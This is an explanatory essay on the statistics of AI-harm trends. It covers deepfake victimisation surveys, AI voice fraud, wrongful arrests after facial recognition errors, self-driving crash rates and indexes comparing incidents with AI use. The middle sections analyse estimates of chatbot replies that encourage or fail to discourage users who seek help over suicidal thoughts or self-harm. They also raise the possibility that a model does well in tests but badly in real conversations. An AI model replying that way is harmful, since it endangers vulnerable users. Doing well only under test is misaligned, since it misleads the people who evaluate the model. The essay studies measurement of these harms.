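Surveys can reach people whose experiences never made the news. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites a survey in ten countries in which 2.2% of respondents said that somebody had made sexual images of them without consent. It also cites a finding that 15% of British adults had seen deepfake pornography. Only the first figure measures how many people were victims, since the second can rise without any new victims when more people watch the same video. Even so, systematic data on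 how common and severe these harms are remain limited, according to the review.

A figure as low as 2.2% is hard to track. In a random sample of 2,000 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6% to 2.8%. Researchers would need about 6,200 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% at the usual 5% significance level.

Careless answers distort survey estimates more when the harm is rare. If 2.2% of respondents answer "yes", and 1% of people who were never victims do so by mistake, about 45% of the "yes" answers are false. Other errors make the estimate too low. A victim may never learn that her classmates shared a fake image of her in a private group, or may be too embarrassed to admit it even to an interviewer.

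People also tend to remember a striking event as more recent than it was, so a question about the past year picks up some older cases. Asking whether something has *ever* happened avoids this problem, but it counts cases from all earlier years. If the share answering yes rises from 2.2% to 3% over two years, the rate of new cases may still have been falling the whole time.

Fraud victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. In a study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time. The FBI's 2025 report on internet crime was the first with a section on AI. About 6% of its 73,000 investment fraud complaints (about 4,400) mentioned AI, but about 85% of the 73,000 concerned the type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with synthetic media. The share involving AI could lie almost anywhere between 6%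 and 85%. As more victims hear about cloned voices, more will blame AI, whether or not the fraudster used it.

Researchers can limit this by asking about the harm before they mention AI: "In the past six months, did you lose money to someone who pretended to be a person you know?" They can then ask whether the respondent thinks AI was involved, and why. Answers to the first question give a trend in impersonation fraud that doesn't depend on how much people know about AI, while answers to the second give only a trend in what victims believe about AI's involvement.

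Wording matters less when researchers want to understand cases rather than count them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, some from relatives and partners. The form for second-hand accounts includes the question "How did their behavior or emotions change after connecting with the AI?" This wording presupposes a change and hints that the AI caused it. It may draw out useful detail, but respondents choose to take part, and nobody knows how many other people had similar conversations without harm.

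People are more reliable on whether they use AI at all. Mengesha and colleagues cite three American surveys from 2025 that could help to measure exposure:

- In April and May, 52% of teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 12% said they used them for emotional support.
- In October, 35% of adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI at least weekly for mental health support.
- In December, the firm Rock Health found that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024.

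Of these three results, only Rock Health's includes a comparison with an earlier year. That comparison shows growth in use but doesn't measure how often the advice did harm.

### A structured question and four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues have proposed a standard procedure for combining such partial sources. The analyst starts with a question in a fixed form, asking how many risk events happen in a given period among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm. In their chatbot case, the subjects are conversations between Americans and chatbots, the opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is a reply that encourages or fails to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year. Fixing all four parts in advance stops the analyst from comparing different kinds of events across years, such as suicides in one year and alarming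 screenshots in the next.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Direct measurement from an authoritative source comes first, then a combination of indirect figures, then a range from experts. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Otherwise the two trends place the harm in one of four categories:

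| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

A change of less than about 5% counts as flat, which makes the case unclassifiable. The names can mislead, because harm can be called "mitigating" while the number of people hurt rises.

Mengesha and colleagues leave the trend unclassified in three of the five cases they describe in detail. One of the three is wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. In the AIID, six matching records from 2022 involve six people, and six from 2024 involve between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases in each of those years. Neither source records how many searches the police ran, so Mengesha and colleagues are right not to classify the trend.

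Self-driving cars do get a category, with the method putting 91% of the weight on "mitigating". Crashes in the federal data rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage estimate depends on the share driven by Waymo, the largest operator. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two figures for that share, 49% and 68%, but the 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, not mileage. Using either figure alone gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, still below the 2024 rate. However, the government stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, and the calculation doesn't adjust for that.

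### The self-harm estimate, step by step

For the chatbot case, Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure by multiplying the number of American users by OpenAI's 0.15%, then estimate harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed share of bad replies. They estimate that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while exposure tripled.

Dividing harm by exposure cancels the 0.15% and the total number of users. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes entirely from the assumed share of bad replies, which drops to 20% and then to 8% as ChatGPT's default model changes twice in the second half of 2025.

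The annual totals also don't show how harm changed within 2025. In January 2024, 34 million users × 0.15% × 60% gives about 31,000 harmful conversations a week. In December 2025, 243 million × 0.15% × 8% gives about 29,000. If the number of users grew steadily during 2025, the weekly figure reached roughly 150,000 in July. On these inputs, 2025 was a worse year than 2024, but by December weekly harm had returned to about its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise that reverses within a period.

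The next table varies the main assumptions. The alternatives are illustrative.

| Change to the assumptions | Growth in total harm, 2024 to 2025 | Share of bad replies, 2024 | Share of bad replies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 60% | 33% |
| 0.10% of users were at risk in 2024, not 0.15% | 2.5 times | 60% | 33% |
| 0.30% of users were at risk in 2024, not 0.15% | 0.8 times | 60% | 33% |
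| One user in five kept the older model | 1.9 times | 60% | 39% |
| Competitors had 35% of conversations in 2025 and didn't improve | 2.1 times | 60% | 43% |

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and nobody has a matching figure for 2024. If the true share was above 0.25% that year, total harm fell from 2024 to 2025. This could have happened if early users were more troubled than the hundreds of millions who joined later. A small error rate would also distort the 0.15% figure. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, two-thirds of the users it flagged would be false alarms.

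The change in total harm also depends on how much exposure grew. In Rock Health's survey, the number of adults using chatbots for health information doubled. If relevant conversations had also doubled, total harm would have risen by only about 11%. Total harm rises only if exposure grows by a factor of more than 1.8.

The fall in the rate per conversation is less sensitive to these changes. Even if no other company had improved its chatbot, the average would still have fallen from 60% to about 43%. Its weakness is that all the shares of bad replies come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations. In those tests, the share fell from 60% to 8%. If one real conversation in ten were that difficult, and both the old and the new model replied badly 2% of the time in the rest, the real share would fall from 7.8% to 2.6%, which is still a large improvement. The improvement could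 be smaller or absent if the new model does well in tests but badly in conversations that last for weeks.

To check this, outside reviewers would have to grade random samples of real conversations from both years by the same rules, without knowing which model wrote the replies. OpenAI would have to give them access, and users' privacy makes that difficult.

Mengesha and colleagues' simulation gives "mitigating" 58.6% of the weight. It assumes that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and it moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the random draws for a trend point in different directions. Without that step, the same inputs give "mitigating" about 82% and "escalating" 14%. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

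The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although one was calculated from the other. If the user numbers are 20% too high, both estimates are 20% too high and the rate doesn't change, but the simulation counts that error as uncertainty about the rate. The uncertainty that matters is whether OpenAI's tests resemble real use, and the simulation accounts for it only through the factor of two, which is a guess.

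### When stable biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that their categories can be more reliable than the estimates behind them, because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods using the same method. This is true of any error that multiplies both years' estimates by the same factor, as a constant recording probability does.

However, the bias can change even when the method stays fixed. Within about a year, the share of American covid cases that were recorded rose from one in three to nearly all and fell back again, because people changed how they tested. The chatbot estimate applies OpenAI's figures to its competitors, whose share of users grew from around 20% to around 40%. Any difference between OpenAI and its competitors therefore affects the estimate for 2025 about twice as much as the one for 2024.

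Some errors distort a trend even when they stay constant. In the survey where 1% of people who were never victims tick "yes" by mistake, a rise in "yes" answers from 2.2% to 3.4% is growth by a factor of about 1.5, but the true share has doubled, from about 1.2% to 2.4%. A constant rate of false reports makes both growth and decline look proportionally smaller than they are.

It therefore helps to work out how much a bias would have to change to reverse a result. The change in the self-harm rate would reverse only if the tests understated bad replies by a factor 1.8 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. That is possible but would need a specific explanation. Almost any shift in reporting could reverse a 10% change in an incident count.

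### Comparing incidents with the growth of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 paper on insuring AI, uses two indexes to compare the growth of incidents involving general-purpose AI with the growth of its use. The incident index averages four series: AIID incidents, lawsuits, and two sets of figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines business spending on AI models, users of ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages, and the amount of text that models process, measured in tokens.

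From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The paper repeats the calculation with one or two series left out each time, and incidents per unit of use fall in 44 of the 45 versions. But all 45 versions draw on the same nine series, so they aren't independent tests, and leaving out a series can't reveal a bias that the others share.

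The paper also discusses how each series could mislead. The last column below works out what that would do to the measured fall.

| Series | Source of bias | Effect on the measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents | More attention adds reports, but routine incidents get less coverage | Exaggerates it if lost coverage matters more, as the paper suspects |
| Company bans and reports | Companies invest more in detection, and count harms they prevented | Understates it |
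| Lawsuits | Filings depend on the legal market as well as on harm | Unclear |
| Business spending | Prices for the same performance have fallen | Understates it |
| Tokens | Newer models use far more tokens per task, though efficiency gains work the other way | Probably exaggerates it |
| Active users | Counts people, not how much they use AI | Understates it if each person uses AI more |

The lawsuits fit the purpose least well. The filter kept cases that mention training datasets, and the paper's records include a newspaper's copyright suit against OpenAI. Such suits concern how a company built its model, so there is no reason to expect more of them as people send more messages.

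The ratio rises in only one version, which leaves out both the AIID and the lawsuits and uses only the company figures. The paper rightly attributes the rise to missing data, since several of the company series have no figures for 2023 and one starts at zero. But these problems also mean the company figures can't confirm the 80% fall. A clear fall in them would have been the best evidence available, because they are the incident series most likely to exaggerate growth in harm.

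The only comparison within a single company covers OpenAI from 2024 to 2025. Its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages 5.8-fold, so actions and reports fell by 12.5% relative to messages. The calculation leaves out a mass removal of shared links that made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. Excluding it was sensible because the company was retiring a feature, but this choice clearly changes the result by more than the 12.5% fall. The figures are consistent with a modest improvement per message, or none.

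### When sources with opposite biases agree

Two flawed sources can still show the direction of a trend if an analyst knows whether each one overstates or understates it. If news reports exaggerate the growth of a harm because attention is rising, and a survey understates it because a growing share of victims never find out they were harmed, the true growth lies between the two estimates.

| News reports | Survey | What follows |
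|---|---|---|
| Up 4-fold | Up 1.2-fold | Harm rose, by a factor of 1.2 to 4 |
| Up 4-fold | Down by a fifth | Harm may have risen or fallen |
| Down by a fifth | Down by half | Harm fell, by between a fifth and a half |

In the last row, the news reports are enough to show that harm fell, because their bias would make it appear to rise. A rise in news reports is therefore weak evidence of rising harm on its own. Averaging the sources, as the insurance paper does with its incident series, is less safe than treating them as limits, because the errors cancel in an average only if they are equally large.

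Both sources also have to measure the same harm, and the analyst has to know how each bias affects estimated *growth*, not just the level. For the AIID, it is uncertain whether the bias makes growth look too slow or too fast. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the database may be recording a smaller share of incidents as they become routine, which would understate growth. The surge in reports about chatbots and self-harm, however, looks more like the effect of rising attention, which would overstate it.

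Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they share a bias. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) combines FBI complaints, a watchdog's monitoring of AI-generated child abuse videos, the AIID, surveys of victims and documented cases, and argues that together they establish the direction and approximate size of deepfake harms. Publicity about deepfakes could raise nearly all of these figures by prompting victims to file complaints, watchdogs to look for videos and contributors to submit incidents.

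The paper's harm indicators rise by several orders of magnitude, so publicity is less likely to explain the whole increase. No more than 100% of cases can be recorded, so better reporting alone can produce a hundredfold rise only if 1% or less were recorded at the start. Older surveys put that share at about 4.8% for complaints about ordinary fraud, which is too high for reporting alone to explain such a rise. The share could have been below 1% for a new kind of deepfake that nobody was yet looking for, so reporting could still explain a hundredfold rise there.
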